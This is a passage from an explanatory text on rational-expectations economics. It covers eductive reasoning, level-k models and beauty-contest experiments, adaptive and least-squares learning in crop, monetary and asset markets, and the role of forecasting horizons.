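Models of whole economies can fail the test too. In *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014) examined a standard model in which changes in productivity drive booms and recessions. The model has only one rational-expectations equilibrium, but people's plans are so sensitive to their expectations that reasoning never leads them to it, even if they consider only small departures from it.

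### What can rational players rule out?

Guesnerie took the method from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices, and the rational-expectations equilibrium of a crop market is a Nash equilibrium among farmers. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows if players know only the game and that everyone is rational. A choice is *rationalizable* if it is the best reply to some belief about what the others will do, and every choice which that belief allows can be justified in the same way, and so on without end.

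This rules out nothing for Holmes and Moriarty, because their chain of guess and counter-guess runs in a circle and can justify either man choosing either station.

Bernheim constructed a game in which each player has a definite equilibrium choice, but a similar circle also supports other choices. Players who avoided the equilibrium and were equally good at outguessing each other would earn 3.5 each on average, compared with 3 in equilibrium. Bernheim concluded that whether people expect one another to play the equilibrium is a question "of psychology, not rationality".

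### Where does the first range come from?

The farmers could begin narrowing the range only because they already agreed that the price would be between 40 and 80. In Market A, demand alone provides a starting limit. Nobody buys at a price above 90, so farmers never plant more than 90 tonnes, and the price cannot fall below 45. Farmers therefore plant at least 45 tonnes, so the price cannot exceed 67.5, and so on. In Market B, nobody buys at a price above 150, but farmers who expected that price would grow 450 tonnes, which is more than buyers would take even for free, so every price from 0 to 150 remains possible.

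In some markets demand never falls to zero, however high the price, so the farmers have no natural price ceiling to start from. Guesnerie suggested that a government could announce one. If the announcement is credible and α lies between −1 and 1 at every price, the farmers can reason their way to the equilibrium even from a very high ceiling. In Market B, an announcement would help only if it fixed the price at 60.

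Letting some farmers plant later is more useful in Market B. Suppose half the farmers plant winter wheat, and the other half see how much the first half planted before sowing spring wheat. Each one-unit rise in the second group's average forecast lowers the price by only 0.75, so its members can work out the price by reasoning. The first group can anticipate this. If its members expect a price of 40, they plant 60 tonnes and the price is about 68.6. If they expect 80, they plant 120 tonnes and the price is about 51.4. This range is narrower than 40 to 80, and further rounds of reasoning narrow it to 60. Guesnerie proved that with two planting dates, reasoning can succeed as long as farmers respond to prices less than twice as strongly as buyers do.

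### Stopping after a few rounds

Nobody reasons through infinitely many rounds. Guesnerie thought that one, two or three rounds might reasonably approximate what people do. Models of level-n reasoning (usually written "level-k") make this precise. A level-0 farmer forecasts without thinking about the other farmers. A level-1 farmer assumes that everyone else is level 0 and works out the resulting price. A level-2 farmer assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. Economists also use these models to study how people respond to a central bank's promises about interest rates.

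Suppose level-0 farmers expect last season's price, which was 40. The table also includes the asset-like laboratory market, where α is 20/21.

| Level | Forecast in A | Forecast in B | Forecast in the asset-like market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | 90 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 55 | 15 | 41.9 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 127.5 | 42.7 |

In Markets A and B, the forecasts at successive levels of reasoning match those that naive farmers make season by season, so extra rounds move the forecast toward equilibrium in A and away from it in B. The asset-like market is eductively stable, but three rounds barely change the forecast. People who reason for only a few rounds may therefore stay far from an equilibrium they would reach with unlimited reasoning.

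The price also depends on the mix of levels. If every farmer in Market B is level 1, the price is 15, and if every farmer is level 2, it is 127.5. With half of each, the farmers' errors largely cancel out, so the average forecast is 52.5 and the price is 71.25.

### The beauty contest and the guessing game

John Maynard Keynes described this kind of thinking in 1936 with an imaginary newspaper competition. Readers choose the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average preference of all the readers. Each reader should therefore choose the faces they expect others to choose, knowing that the others are doing the same.

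Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, turned the contest into an experiment, using a game she had seen in a class taught by Guesnerie. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to p times the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. Nagel used p = 1/2 with 48 people, p = 2/3 with 67 and p = 4/3 with 51. Keynes's contest corresponds to p = 1. That value would not reveal how deeply people reason, because somebody who expects an average of 50 should then choose 50 at every level of reasoning above 0.

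The game works like a price equation with μ = 0 and α = p. With p = 2/3, the target cannot exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to choose a higher number. If everyone knows this, nobody has a reason to go above 44.4, and repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on until only 0 is left. With p = 4/3, the same reasoning rules out no numbers, and the game has equilibria at 0 and 100.

In the first round, the average guess was 27.05 for p = 1/2, 36.73 for p = 2/3 and 60.12 for p = 4/3. If level 0 guesses 50, levels 1 and 2 guess 25 and 12.5 when p = 1/2, and 33.3 and 22.2 when p = 2/3. Almost half the guesses in these two versions were near the level 1 or level 2 guess, and few were in between. In all three versions, only 6 to 10 per cent of guesses reflected three or more steps of reasoning.

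Nobody chose 0 when p was below 1, and 0 would have been a poor choice. The best guesses were about 13.5 and 25, close to level 2. A player who understood the game perfectly and also understood the other players would have stopped reasoning at about that level.

Guesses moved towards equilibrium with repetition. By the fourth round, more than half were below 1 for p = 1/2, although only one guess was for p = 2/3. With p = 4/3, 68 per cent of the players chose 100. But when p was below 1, the players did not seem to be reasoning more deeply. Two steps from the previous round's average remained the most common depth, and guesses fell mainly because that average kept falling. Nagel found that about 73 per cent of the changes players made after a losing guess fitted a simpler rule, in which a player whose guess was too high relative to the previous average aims lower relative to the next one,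 and a player whose guess was too low aims higher.

### Who is level 0?

The economist is free to choose what level-0 farmers expect. If they expect 50 instead of 40, the level-3 forecast changes by only 1.25 in Market A, but in Market B it drops from 127.5 to 93.75. If they expect 60, farmers at every level forecast perfectly. An economist who can choose the level-0 expectation to suit each market can explain many different outcomes after the fact.

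Researchers have responded by measuring level 0. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had 72 students play Nagel's game with p = 2/3 in teams of two. Each student proposed a number and wrote a message to persuade their partner, which gave them a reason to explain their thinking. The average proposal was 36.56, almost the same as Nagel's. Thirty-five students revealed what they thought unstrategic players would choose, and their estimates averaged 57.57. The eleven students who showed no strategic reasoning proposed 49.82 on average. The difference between these two averages was not statistically significant.

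This agreement disappeared in another game. Ten boxes in a row are labelled, from left to right, 19 down to 11 and then 20. Each player chooses a box and receives its number in points, plus 20 more if it is immediately to the left of their opponent's. Economists usually assume that level 0 takes the 20. Level 1 then takes the 11 next to it, and each further level moves one box to the left, so only level 9 takes the 19. Yet most people choose 19 or 20. Wang and colleagues found that only 12 of the 31 unstrategic players took the 20, while eight took the 19. The best reply to that mixture of choices is 19, which makes it a level-1 choice. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether somebody who chose 19 reasoned one step or nine without knowing what level 0 does in that game.

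### Does each person have a fixed depth?

If depth of reasoning were a stable trait, economists could measure it in one game and use it to predict the same person's behaviour in another. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) found that people's levels were moderately stable within one family of games but not at all stable within another. *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* (Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 27 per cent of people had the same estimated level in both families.

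Cooper and colleagues then tested consistency more directly, with 20 games in five classes. In three of the classes, a level-1 player should react to changes in their own payoffs but not in their rival's, and a level-2 player should do the reverse. Only about a fifth of the players clearly followed either pattern within a class, and almost nobody followed the same pattern in all three.

One reply is that depth of reasoning should vary, because thinking takes effort. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Penta and Alaoui (2016) model people as if they weigh the effort of another step against its benefit. Cooper and colleagues found higher levels when deeper reasoning paid more, but they concluded that changing incentives could not easily explain the inconsistency.

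Players may also stop early because they expect others to. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* reports a 2025 experiment with people and language models as opponents. It included a guessing game against computerised players that chose at random, and 59 of the 72 human players gave the best reply. Most people can therefore take the first step when they know what the others will do, so a low guess against human opponents need not mean that they cannot reason further. Georganas and colleagues found that some players changed their choices against opponents with high scores on reasoning tests, but neither the players' own scores nor their levels predicted who would do so.

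Part of the apparent inconsistency may come from inferring levels from choices alone. Wang and colleagues found that players' levels in the guessing game and the game with boxes had a correlation of −0.02 when inferred from choices and about 0.26 when inferred from written messages, though the evidence for the second figure is weak. Gill and Rosokha (2026) also found in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* that cognitive ability and experience predict higher levels in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted not to cooperate.

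For forecasting a price, the mix of levels in the market matters more than any one farmer's level. Cooper and colleagues fitted a level-n model to four classes of games, and it predicted the overall pattern of choices in a fifth class well, even though individuals kept switching levels. But Georganas and colleagues found that the mix was unstable across guessing games, so an economist cannot assume that a mix measured in one market will hold in another.

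## Can agents learn the equilibrium from data?

Farmers in Market B cannot reason their way to a price of 60, but even farmers who know nothing about supply and demand can find it by keeping records. Economists who study adaptive learning assume that people forecast much as economists do, by picking a statistical rule, estimating its numbers from past data, and updating the estimates as new data arrive. The idea behind this is that the people in a model should be about as smart as economists, which Evans and McGough call the cognitive consistency principle.

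In the simplest case, farmers believe that the price varies at random around some constant a, and they estimate a by averaging all past prices. Each season then has three steps:

1. The farmers forecast a price of a, the average so far. This is their perceived law of motion.
2. They plant for that price, so the actual price is μ + αa plus noise. This is the actual law of motion.
3. They add the new price to their records and recalculate the average.

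The farmers' forecasts therefore influence the data from which they learn. In Market B, where price = 150 − 1.5 × expected price, the sequence after a season with a price of 40 is as follows, leaving the noise aside:

| Season | Forecast | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 65 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 60.8 | 58.75 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 59.5 |

Naive farmers in the same market cause ever wider price swings. The averaging farmers differ only in the weight they give to the latest price, which is one half after the first season, one third after the second, and so on. They use the adaptive rule, but with a gain that shrinks as their records grow.

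### Why small steps succeed where reasoning fails

Suppose the farmers believe a, while the equilibrium price is a* = μ/(1 − α). The average price that results from their belief differs from the belief itself by

**μ + αa − a = (1 − α) × (a* − a)**

If α is below 1, the right-hand side is positive whenever the belief is too low and negative whenever it is too high, so new prices move the average towards the equilibrium. If α is above 1, a belief that is too low leads to prices that are lower still, and the average moves away. Economists call an equilibrium E-stable if beliefs return to it when they move continuously in the direction of μ + αa − a. In a crop market α is negative, so the equilibrium is always E-stable.

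Eductive reasoning also requires α to be above −1, because each round replaces the old belief entirely, while averaging replaces only part of it. In Market B, adaptive forecasts settle with any gain below 0.8, and the averaging farmers' gain never exceeds one half. If α were −10, the first few averages would overshoot badly, but the steps would eventually become small enough for the forecasts to settle. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, point out that gradual adjustment can succeed when full replacement fails.

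E-stability can also help choose among several equilibria. In the election where voters like to join the winning side, forecasts of 40, 50 and 60 per cent for Smith would each come true. Suppose a pollster forecasts each election by averaging past results. Near 50, each one-point change in the forecast moves Smith's share by two points, so an average of 51 leads to a result of 52, and the average climbs towards 60. An average of 49 falls towards 40. Learning therefore rules out 50, but the starting point decides between the other two. Learning need not lead to the outcome people would prefer, and QuantEcon's *Adaptive Agents in an Overlapping Generations Monetary Economy* cites a counterexample by Benjamin Bental.

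People may be unable to learn an equilibrium even when it is the only one. James Bullard and Kaushik Mitra studied rules by which a central bank sets interest rates in response to last period's inflation and output. Evans and McGough report that some of these rules give the economy a single bounded rational-expectations solution that is not E-stable.

### What do the convergence theorems assume?

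When prices contain noise, a run of unusual harvests could mislead farmers, and their errors could then change later prices. Economists therefore had to prove that such errors die out.

Margaret Bray studied the averaging rule in 1982, with noise that is independent across seasons. In Marcet and Sargent's restatement of her model, the average converges to the equilibrium with probability one if α is below 1 and with probability zero if α is above 1.

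In Bray and Eugene Savin's (1986) model, people have more to estimate. Before planting, farmers observe variables that shift supply, such as costs, and estimate each variable's effect on the price by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. They know which variables matter and that the relationship is linear. In Market A with persistent harvest shocks, for example, they would have to learn that each extra tonne last season lowers the price by 0.2. Bray and Savin proved convergence for α below 1, assuming that the variables are independent over time.

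Marcet and Sargent developed a general method that covers these models and others, and that does not require the observed variables to be independent over time. They showed that least-squares estimates can settle only at a rational-expectations equilibrium, and that they cannot settle at one that is E-unstable. To prove that the estimates do reach an E-stable equilibrium, they needed several assumptions:

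- People's rule includes every variable that affects the outcome, which excludes cases where some people have relevant private information.
- The underlying shocks are independent over time and are not too extreme.
- The estimates do not wander too far from the equilibrium.

The last condition is often hard to verify, so economists may impose it with a "projection facility", which makes people reject any estimate outside a range fixed in advance. Marcet and Sargent interpret this as people ignoring observations that conflict with their prior beliefs. In one of their examples, firms learn how fast their industry's capital grows. A limit is reasonable in this case, because a firm that expected capital to grow fast enough would have no well-defined best plan. But the economist chooses the range, so the proof assumes part of what it is meant to establish.

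In a 2001 book, George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja extended the method to models with many variables or several equilibria. With several equilibria, convergence is usually local, so people learn an equilibrium only if they start close enough to it. The results also depend on how people estimate. *Generalized Stochastic Gradient Learning* (Evans, Honkapohja and Williams, 2005) studies a different updating method, whose stability conditions differ from E-stability. That method is sensitive to units of measurement, so recording harvests in kilograms instead of tonnes can change how people learn.

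Even when forecasters are certain to converge on the equilibrium, they may take far too long for it to matter. In the asset-like laboratory market, where α is 20/21, forecasters who start from a single price of 40 and predict the average of all prices so far need about three million periods to halve the gap to the equilibrium price of 60. Naive forecasters need about fifteen. According to QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, learning reaches the usual statistical speed, at which four times as much data halves the typical error, only if the pull towards equilibrium is strong enough. In a market with a single price to learn, α must be below 0.5.

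### Learners who never settle

Giving every past price the same weight makes sense only if the market never changes. People who suspect it does may give more weight to recent data by keeping the gain λ fixed. Constant-gain learning applies the adaptive rule to the coefficients of a forecasting rule, not just to the forecast itself. Evans and McGough put typical gains for quarterly economic data between 0.01 and 0.05. An observation loses half its weight in about 17 years at a gain of 0.01, and in about three and a half years at 0.05.

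With a fixed gain, people's estimates keep reacting to the latest noise and never settle. Their forecasts fluctuate around the equilibrium and make the price fluctuate more than it would under rational expectations. If people learn only the average price, the variance of the price increases by the proportion

**α²λ / [(1 − α)(2 − λ(1 − α))]**

With λ = 0.1, constant-gain learning raises the variance of the price by about 1 per cent in Market A and 5 per cent in Market B, but by 95 per cent in the asset-like market. The effect is therefore small in a typical crop market but can be large where forecasts are almost self-fulfilling.

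Evans and McGough also simulated a crop market in which farmers learn how the price depends on a cost variable. After 500 seasons, the government unexpectedly imposes a 50 per cent sales tax. Farmers plant less and the price jumps. If farmers had rational expectations, the price would go straight to its new normal level. The learning farmers at first wrongly attribute the jump to a stronger effect of costs on the price, so they cut their planting further and the price overshoots. They soon correct the mistake as new data arrive.

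### Forecasting from the wrong variables

Real forecasters rarely know every variable that matters. Suppose the price in Market A also depends on home and export orders, both measured as distances from normal, and that farmers could see both before planting:

price = 90 − 0.5 × expected price + home orders + export orders

Home and export orders tend to rise together. When home orders are 1 above normal, export orders are on average 0.5 above normal. The farmers look only at home orders. If they expect the price to rise by c for each unit of home orders, it actually rises by 1 + 0.5 − 0.5c on average, which equals the rise they expect when c = 1. Farmers who used both kinds of orders would raise their price forecast by only two thirds for each unit of either.

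Economists call this outcome a restricted-perceptions equilibrium. People use the best forecasting rule of the kind they consider, given that everyone else does the same, but the true relationship is of another kind. The farmers see no pattern when they compare their errors with home orders, so they have no reason to change the coefficient. They would see a pattern if they compared their errors with export orders. The farmers can learn this equilibrium if α is below 1, the same condition as before.

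Some farmers might then switch to export orders. If everyone watches home orders and plants more when they rise, the extra crop offsets part of the effect of home orders on the price, and export orders become the better guide. If both kinds of orders have a variance of 1, switching reduces the variance of a farmer's errors from 0.75 to about 0.19. William Branch and Evans studied people who choose between incomplete rules like these. Evans and McGough report that people may remain divided between the rules when feedback is negative, and that the economy may have several stable outcomes and switch between them when feedback is positive.

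### A government in an experimentation trap

People may also hold wrong beliefs that no data they see would contradict. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which people's beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. Sargent used the concept to explain the rise of American inflation in the 1970s and its fall in the 1980s under Paul Volcker, chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

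In a simple version of Sargent's model, unemployment averages 5 per cent, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. The public correctly predicts the government's inflation target, so only random deviations from the target affect unemployment. The government doesn't know this. It estimates from past data how unemployment moves with inflation, then chooses the target that it expects to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation.

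Suppose the government has been aiming for 5 per cent inflation. Whenever inflation happens to be a point higher, unemployment is a point lower, so the government concludes that

unemployment = 10 − inflation

The government then believes that zero inflation would mean 10 per cent unemployment, a loss of 10² = 100. Its best choice seems to be 5 per cent inflation, with unemployment also at 5 per cent and a loss of 25 + 25 = 50. But if inflation were zero and everybody expected it, unemployment would still be 5 per cent and the loss would be only 25. The government never tries zero inflation, so its data keep confirming the wrong belief. Cho and colleagues call this an experimentation trap.

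A government that learns by ordinary least squares ends up in this trap, but one that uses a constant gain sometimes escapes. Suppose a chance run of shocks makes the trade-off look weaker, so that a point of inflation seems to reduce unemployment by only 0.8 points. The government then aims for inflation of about 4.4 per cent. The public expects the lower inflation, so unemployment does not rise, and the trade-off looks weaker still. In simulations by Cho and colleagues, inflation falls rapidly to near zero and then gradually climbs back. Once inflation is steady again, random surprises cause most of the variation in recent data, which makes the trade-off reappear.

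The sudden falls in inflation in the simulations resemble Volcker's disinflation, but what happens next depends on the government's initial view of how its coefficients might drift, which is hard to check. QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* shows that with some initial views, inflation falls and stays low forever, while others produce regular cycles instead of rare escapes. Sargent (2008) also cites a different explanation for the high inflation of the 1970s, in which policymakers understood the economy but were trapped by what the public expected of them.

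Sargent and Noah Williams used similar tools in 2025 to explain why the Federal Reserve was slow to raise interest rates when inflation surged in 2021. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reproduces part of their work. A central bank that acts quickly against inflation will see inflation fade quickly, and may conclude that it fades by itself. In the reproduction, a simulated central bank re-estimates how long inflation lasts and recommends an interest rate each quarter. Its recommendations have a correlation of 0.95 with actual rates from 1991 to 2025, and they too barely rise in 2021. If it had still held its beliefs from 2000, when inflation seemed persistent, it would have recommended a rate above 4 per cent before the Federal Reserve started raising rates.

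The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and includes a penalty for changing it, so it is unlikely to differ much from actual policy. The artificial bank also stops learning during 2020 and 2021, because the pandemic figures would otherwise distort its estimates. It therefore could not have learned from the 2021 surge that inflation had become more persistent.

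### Investors who learn from share prices

Learning could have larger effects in the stock market, where the feedback from forecasts to prices is positive. Many earlier models assumed that investors learn about dividends but know exactly how dividends determine share prices. In such models, investors' beliefs cannot drift far, because dividends do not depend on them.

The investors in *Internal rationality, imperfect market knowledge and asset prices* are "internally rational", meaning they make the best decisions given their beliefs. They don't know how the market forms prices, so they have good reason to study past prices.

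Consider again a share that pays a dividend of 3 when the interest rate is 5 per cent. If investors expect its price to grow at a rate g, they will pay

**price = 3 / (0.05 − g)**

When investors expect no growth in a share's price, the price is 60. If they come to expect growth of 1 per cent a year, it jumps to 75. This 25 per cent rise is far more than they expected, so they raise their growth forecast and the price goes up again. If they adjust their forecast by 2 per cent of each error, the price goes from 75 to 85, 92, 95 and then 96. By then it is rising by only about 1 per cent a year, less than the 1.9 per cent they expect. They lower their forecast, and the price slides back towards 60, although the dividend has never changed.

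In *Stock Market Volatility and Learning*, Adam, Marcet and Nicolini (2016) tested a fuller version of this model on American data from 1927 to 2012. The ratio of share prices to quarterly dividends was below 30 in 1932 and close to 350 in 2000. With rational expectations, their model predicts a constant ratio. With learning, the model reproduces the size and persistence of the swings, the volatility of returns, and the tendency of high prices to precede low returns over the next five years.

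The learning model does less well on the equity premium, the extra return on shares compared with bonds. If investors are moderately risk-averse, it explains at most half of the premium. A formal test rejects the whole model when the premium is included, but not when it is left out (p-value 7.1 per cent). In *Stock Price Booms and Expected Capital Gains*, Adam, Beutel and Marcet (2014) report that investors' stated expectations are too optimistic at market peaks and too pessimistic at troughs, as the learning explanation requires.

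### Does learning remove the circularity?

People who learn from past data can make forecasts without first knowing one another's, which answers the circularity objection. The averaging farmers in Market B do not know α, what the others expect, or whether the others are rational. They need only past prices, because those prices already reflect everybody's forecasts. Least squares is also the kind of practical method that DeCanio complained was missing from Muth's theory.

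But farmers can learn the equilibrium rule only if they are already estimating a rule of the right form, as Bray and Savin's farmers are. Real forecasters can compare several rules and keep the best, but this helps only if a good rule is among them. A restricted-perceptions equilibrium may describe real forecasters better, but accepting it means giving up Muth's claim that people's forecasts match the predictions of the relevant theory.

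The market must also stay the same long enough for agents to learn it. Farmers who learned under the old sales tax needed new data after it changed. A constant gain helped them adjust, but it also kept their forecasts from ever settling. Learning is therefore a better defence of rational expectations in old, stable markets than after a new policy, the case that most concerned Lucas.

A more fundamental problem is that everybody else is learning too. In Market A, the effect of an extra tonne on the next season's price falls from 0.3 to 0.2 as farmers learn about it, but each farmer's regression treats it as a constant. Marcet and Sargent acknowledge that people in their models act on a "continually falsified assumption" that the economy follows a fixed rule they know for certain. These people are not fully rational while they learn, even if they end up with rational expectations.

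One reply is that the mistake disappears as learning converges. This is convincing for crop markets, where learning is fast, but not for the asset-like market, where learning could take millions of periods. A better reply for asset markets is that people may be unable to detect the mistake. Adam and colleagues found that actual share prices would not lead investors to reject the beliefs their model assumes. The error in those beliefs was difficult to detect even in data simulated from the model.

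People could also allow for the possibility that the rule is changing, but this may create a new problem. Evans and McGough describe a study in which people weigh two models of a market, a correct one with fixed coefficients and a false one in which a coefficient drifts at random. When feedback is positive, people may settle on the false model. Expecting drift leads them to revise their forecasts more sharply after each surprise, which makes the price drift more.

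*Least Squares Learning?* (Bao, Dai and Duffy, 2023) tested least-squares learning in a laboratory. Participants received the correct form of the rule for forecasting a price level, but had to choose its parameters, which they could adjust over 50 periods. The equilibrium was E-stable, and the forecasts of 93.1 per cent of participants reached it, but only 20.3 per cent of participants behaved like least-squares learners. E-stability may therefore predict whether forecasts reach the equilibrium even when least-squares learning misdescribes how people adjust them. However, the experiment gave participants the form of the rule, which is what real forecasters are least likely to know.

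## How far ahead must learning agents forecast?

A crop farmer forecasts one price for each harvest. A household deciding how much to save has a harder task, because what it can afford this year depends on its income and on interest rates for decades to come. Economists who model learning in such households have to decide how many of those years the households forecast, a choice they could avoid by assuming rational expectations.

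### One household, several horizons

Suppose a household has savings of 200 and earns 100 a year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. At that rate, it wants to spend the same amount every year. It knows its income will fall to 50 in ten years. Like most households in these models, it never dies, because it cares about its descendants as much as itself.

The household could make a lifetime plan by working out the largest constant amount that its savings and all its future income can support. That amount is 79.3 a year, made up of 10 in interest and 69.3 from income. Or it could use a one-period condition, the Euler equation, which relates this year's spending to next year's. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, this household satisfies the equation by spending the same amount this year as it expects to spend next year.

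With rational expectations, the two methods agree. The household correctly expects to spend 79.3 next year, so under the Euler equation it also spends 79.3 now. Because its forecast for next year already reflects everything it knows about later years, economists can leave those years out of the equation.

The methods give different results when the household forecasts from past data. If it has always spent 110, a simple statistical forecast of next year's spending is 110. The Euler equation then implies that it should spend 110 now. The household knows its income will fall, but this knowledge doesn't affect its decision.

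Economists have built learning models with three kinds of horizon:

- In one-step or Euler-equation learning, people forecast their own spending and the interest rate one period ahead, and ignore everything later.
- In infinite-horizon learning, they forecast their income and the interest rate in every future period and then make the best lifetime plan given those forecasts.
- In N-step learning, they plan for N periods. Beyond that they consider only how much wealth they expect to have at the end.

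The table applies these rules to the household. It assumes that the N-step planners expect to end with the 200 they have now.

| Rule | Spending this year |
|---|---|
| One-step | 110 |
| 5-year plan | 110 |
| 15-year plan | 97.2 |
| Infinite horizon | 79.3 |

### Does a one-step rule contradict the agent's own plan?

In *Learning about Monetary Policy Rules when Long-Horizon Expectations Matter*, Preston (2005) argued that people who optimise must forecast far into the future. He objected to one-step learning mainly as internally inconsistent. The household in the example forecasts that it will spend 110 next year, but its own forecasts of income and interest rates imply that the best amount is much lower.

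One-step rules can also ignore wealth. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, and every household earns 100 a year forever and expects to spend what the average household spends, which is also 100. A household with savings of 200 could spend 110 every year but spends only 100. A household that owes 200 can afford only 90 after paying interest but also spends 100, so its debt grows to 210, then 220.5, and so on.

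Honkapohja, Mitra and Evans replied that the one-step rule follows from Preston's model if households have no initial wealth and understand that in equilibrium everyone's spending equals their income. Preston answered that this equality is one of the things people are supposed to be learning. Even if they knew it, people who optimise given their beliefs would not choose the one-step rule.

A stronger reply, in *Finite Horizon Learning* (Branch, Evans and McGough, 2010), is that infinite-horizon learning has its own inconsistency. People in infinite-horizon models, like the learners in Marcet and Sargent's, act as if they would never revise their current beliefs. Preston acknowledges this and calls it the source of non-rational behaviour in his model.

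The problem is worst for distant forecasts. Suppose a household has no savings, discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, and would cut this year's spending by 1 per cent relative to next year's for each extra percentage point of interest. If it expects interest rates to be one point higher for a single year, five years from now, it cuts its spending today by about 0.75 per cent under Preston's rule. If it expects the extra point in every year from now on, it cuts its spending by 20 per cent. People who re-estimate their forecasts every year have good reason not to change their spending by a fifth on the basis of the latest estimate. Branch and colleagues add that most real forecasters have a finite horizon, and that few people could solve an infinite-horizon problem.

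Preston's rule has one clear advantage. If people estimate a statistical model of the right form, their decisions approach the best ones as their estimates improve, which is not generally true of one-step rules. But people who look only one period ahead can still learn to decide well. Branch and colleagues cite a result by Evans and McGough on "shadow price learning", in which people learn from experience how much an extra unit of savings will be worth to them next period and eventually make optimal decisions. The household in the example goes wrong because its forecast of next year's spending leaves out what it knows about its income.

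### Stability and speed

Preston's own results suggest that the horizon does not always matter for stability. In his model, households forecast income, inflation and interest rates indefinitely far ahead, and firms do the same for output and inflation because they may be unable to change their prices for a long time. If the central bank sets interest rates only in response to outside shocks, people cannot learn the rational-expectations equilibrium. If they come to expect higher inflation, borrowing looks cheaper, so they spend more and inflation rises further. People can learn the equilibrium if the bank follows a Taylor rule, which responds to inflation and output, and the response is strong enough that interest rates rise by more than inflation does. Bullard and Mitra had already found the same condition with one-step learning.

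Other policies are more sensitive to the horizon. The 2003 working-paper version of *Learning about Monetary Policy Rules when Long-Horizon Expectations Matter* cites a companion paper in which several rules that earlier studies of learning recommended often cause instability.

Branch and colleagues compared horizons in the Ramsey model, a standard model of saving. Households save by accumulating capital, which firms use in production, and the more capital there is, the lower the interest rate and the higher the wage. The model has a single rational-expectations equilibrium. They tested two versions of N-step learning:

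- N-step Euler learners base their spending on what they expect to spend N periods from now and on the interest rates they expect until then.
- N-step optimal learners make the best N-period plan they can, given their current savings and the savings they expect to have at the end.

Branch and colleagues found numerically, but did not prove, that the equilibrium was E-stable for both versions at every horizon and for every set of parameters they tried. Beliefs converged faster at longer horizons, while at short horizons they converged slowly and could oscillate along the way.

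Longer horizons speed up learning in this model because they strengthen negative feedback. Suppose households overestimate how much everyone will spend over the next N periods. They then expect capital to run down and interest rates to rise, so they spend less today, which contradicts their belief. The more periods of high interest rates they foresee, the more they cut back. For Euler learners this effect grows without limit, so their rule has no infinite-horizon version. Optimal learners react less strongly, and as N grows their behaviour approaches infinite-horizon learning.

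Strong negative feedback can keep people from reasoning their way to the equilibrium, so it is not always an advantage. A similar problem arises in the business-cycle model that Evans, Guesnerie and McGough studied, where short-horizon learning is very stable but long-horizon decisions make the economy less stable.

The horizon alone also does little to explain the size of actual business cycles. According to *Local rationality* (Evans, Li and McGough, 2022), Eusepi and Preston's 2011 model of business cycles with infinite-horizon learning could not match how much consumption varies relative to output. In the American economy that ratio is about 0.50. In a standard model with identical households, it is 0.32 with rational expectations and between 0.32 and 0.34 with shadow price learning. Adding rich and poor households raises it only to 0.36 if they are rational. If they know how to respond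 to changes in their own earnings but have to learn how to respond to booms and recessions, the model can match 0.50 exactly. Rich households remember what a recession was like when they were poor, and cut their spending more than they need to. However, the match depends on the gain, which sets how quickly people discount old data. If they hardly discount it, the ratio is 0.70.

### Would patient investors steady a market?

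Economists had reasons to expect that longer forecasting horizons would make asset prices either more or less stable. Keynes blamed unstable share prices on investors who chase short-term gains, but long-horizon decisions had made the business-cycle model less stable. With a longer horizon, people in an asset market can also project a recent trend further into the future.

*Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing?* (Evans, Hommes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a laboratory market for imaginary chickens. Each chicken lays a fixed number of eggs per period, and each period avian flu has a 5 per cent chance of killing them all and ending the market. With perfect foresight, a chicken is worth 19 times the eggs it lays in a period, so one that lays two is worth 38. Participants forecast either the next period's price or the average price over the next ten periods. A computer then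 traded for them, using the best plan for that horizon and assuming that they would hold as many chickens at the end of it as at the start.

If everyone has the same horizon k, the feedback coefficient in this market is

**α = k × β^k × (1 − β) / (1 − β^k)**

where β = 0.95 is the chance that the market survives each period. This gives 0.95 for one period and about 0.75 for ten. If everyone expects prices to be 10 above the true value, the price comes out 9.5 above it with the short horizon and 7.5 above it with the long one. Long-horizon forecasters therefore see larger errors, and have more reason to correct them. With adaptive forecasts and a gain of 0.5, the gap between the price and its true value takes about 27 periods to halve in the short-horizon market but only five in the long-horizon market.

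The result did not follow from the formula, because people with rational expectations would have produced the same price in every market. Nobody knew, also, whether real people would forecast the same way over one period as over ten.

The experiment had 240 participants in groups of ten, and each group played one or more markets of 20 to 60 periods. Six groups had only short-horizon forecasters, six had only long-horizon forecasters, and the other twelve had 30 or 50 per cent long-horizon forecasters. In the all-short markets, the average gap between the price and the true value was 56 percentage points larger than in the all-long markets, and the price in some bubbles reached several times the true value. With 30 per cent long-horizon forecasters, the gap was 11 points larger than in the all-long markets, and with 50 per cent there was no significant difference.

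The price moved towards its true value in all but one of the markets with only long-horizon forecasters, and in fewer than half of those with only short-horizon forecasters. Where short-horizon forecasters dominated, the price settled at a level that depended partly on the prices people had seen early on, or even in their previous market.

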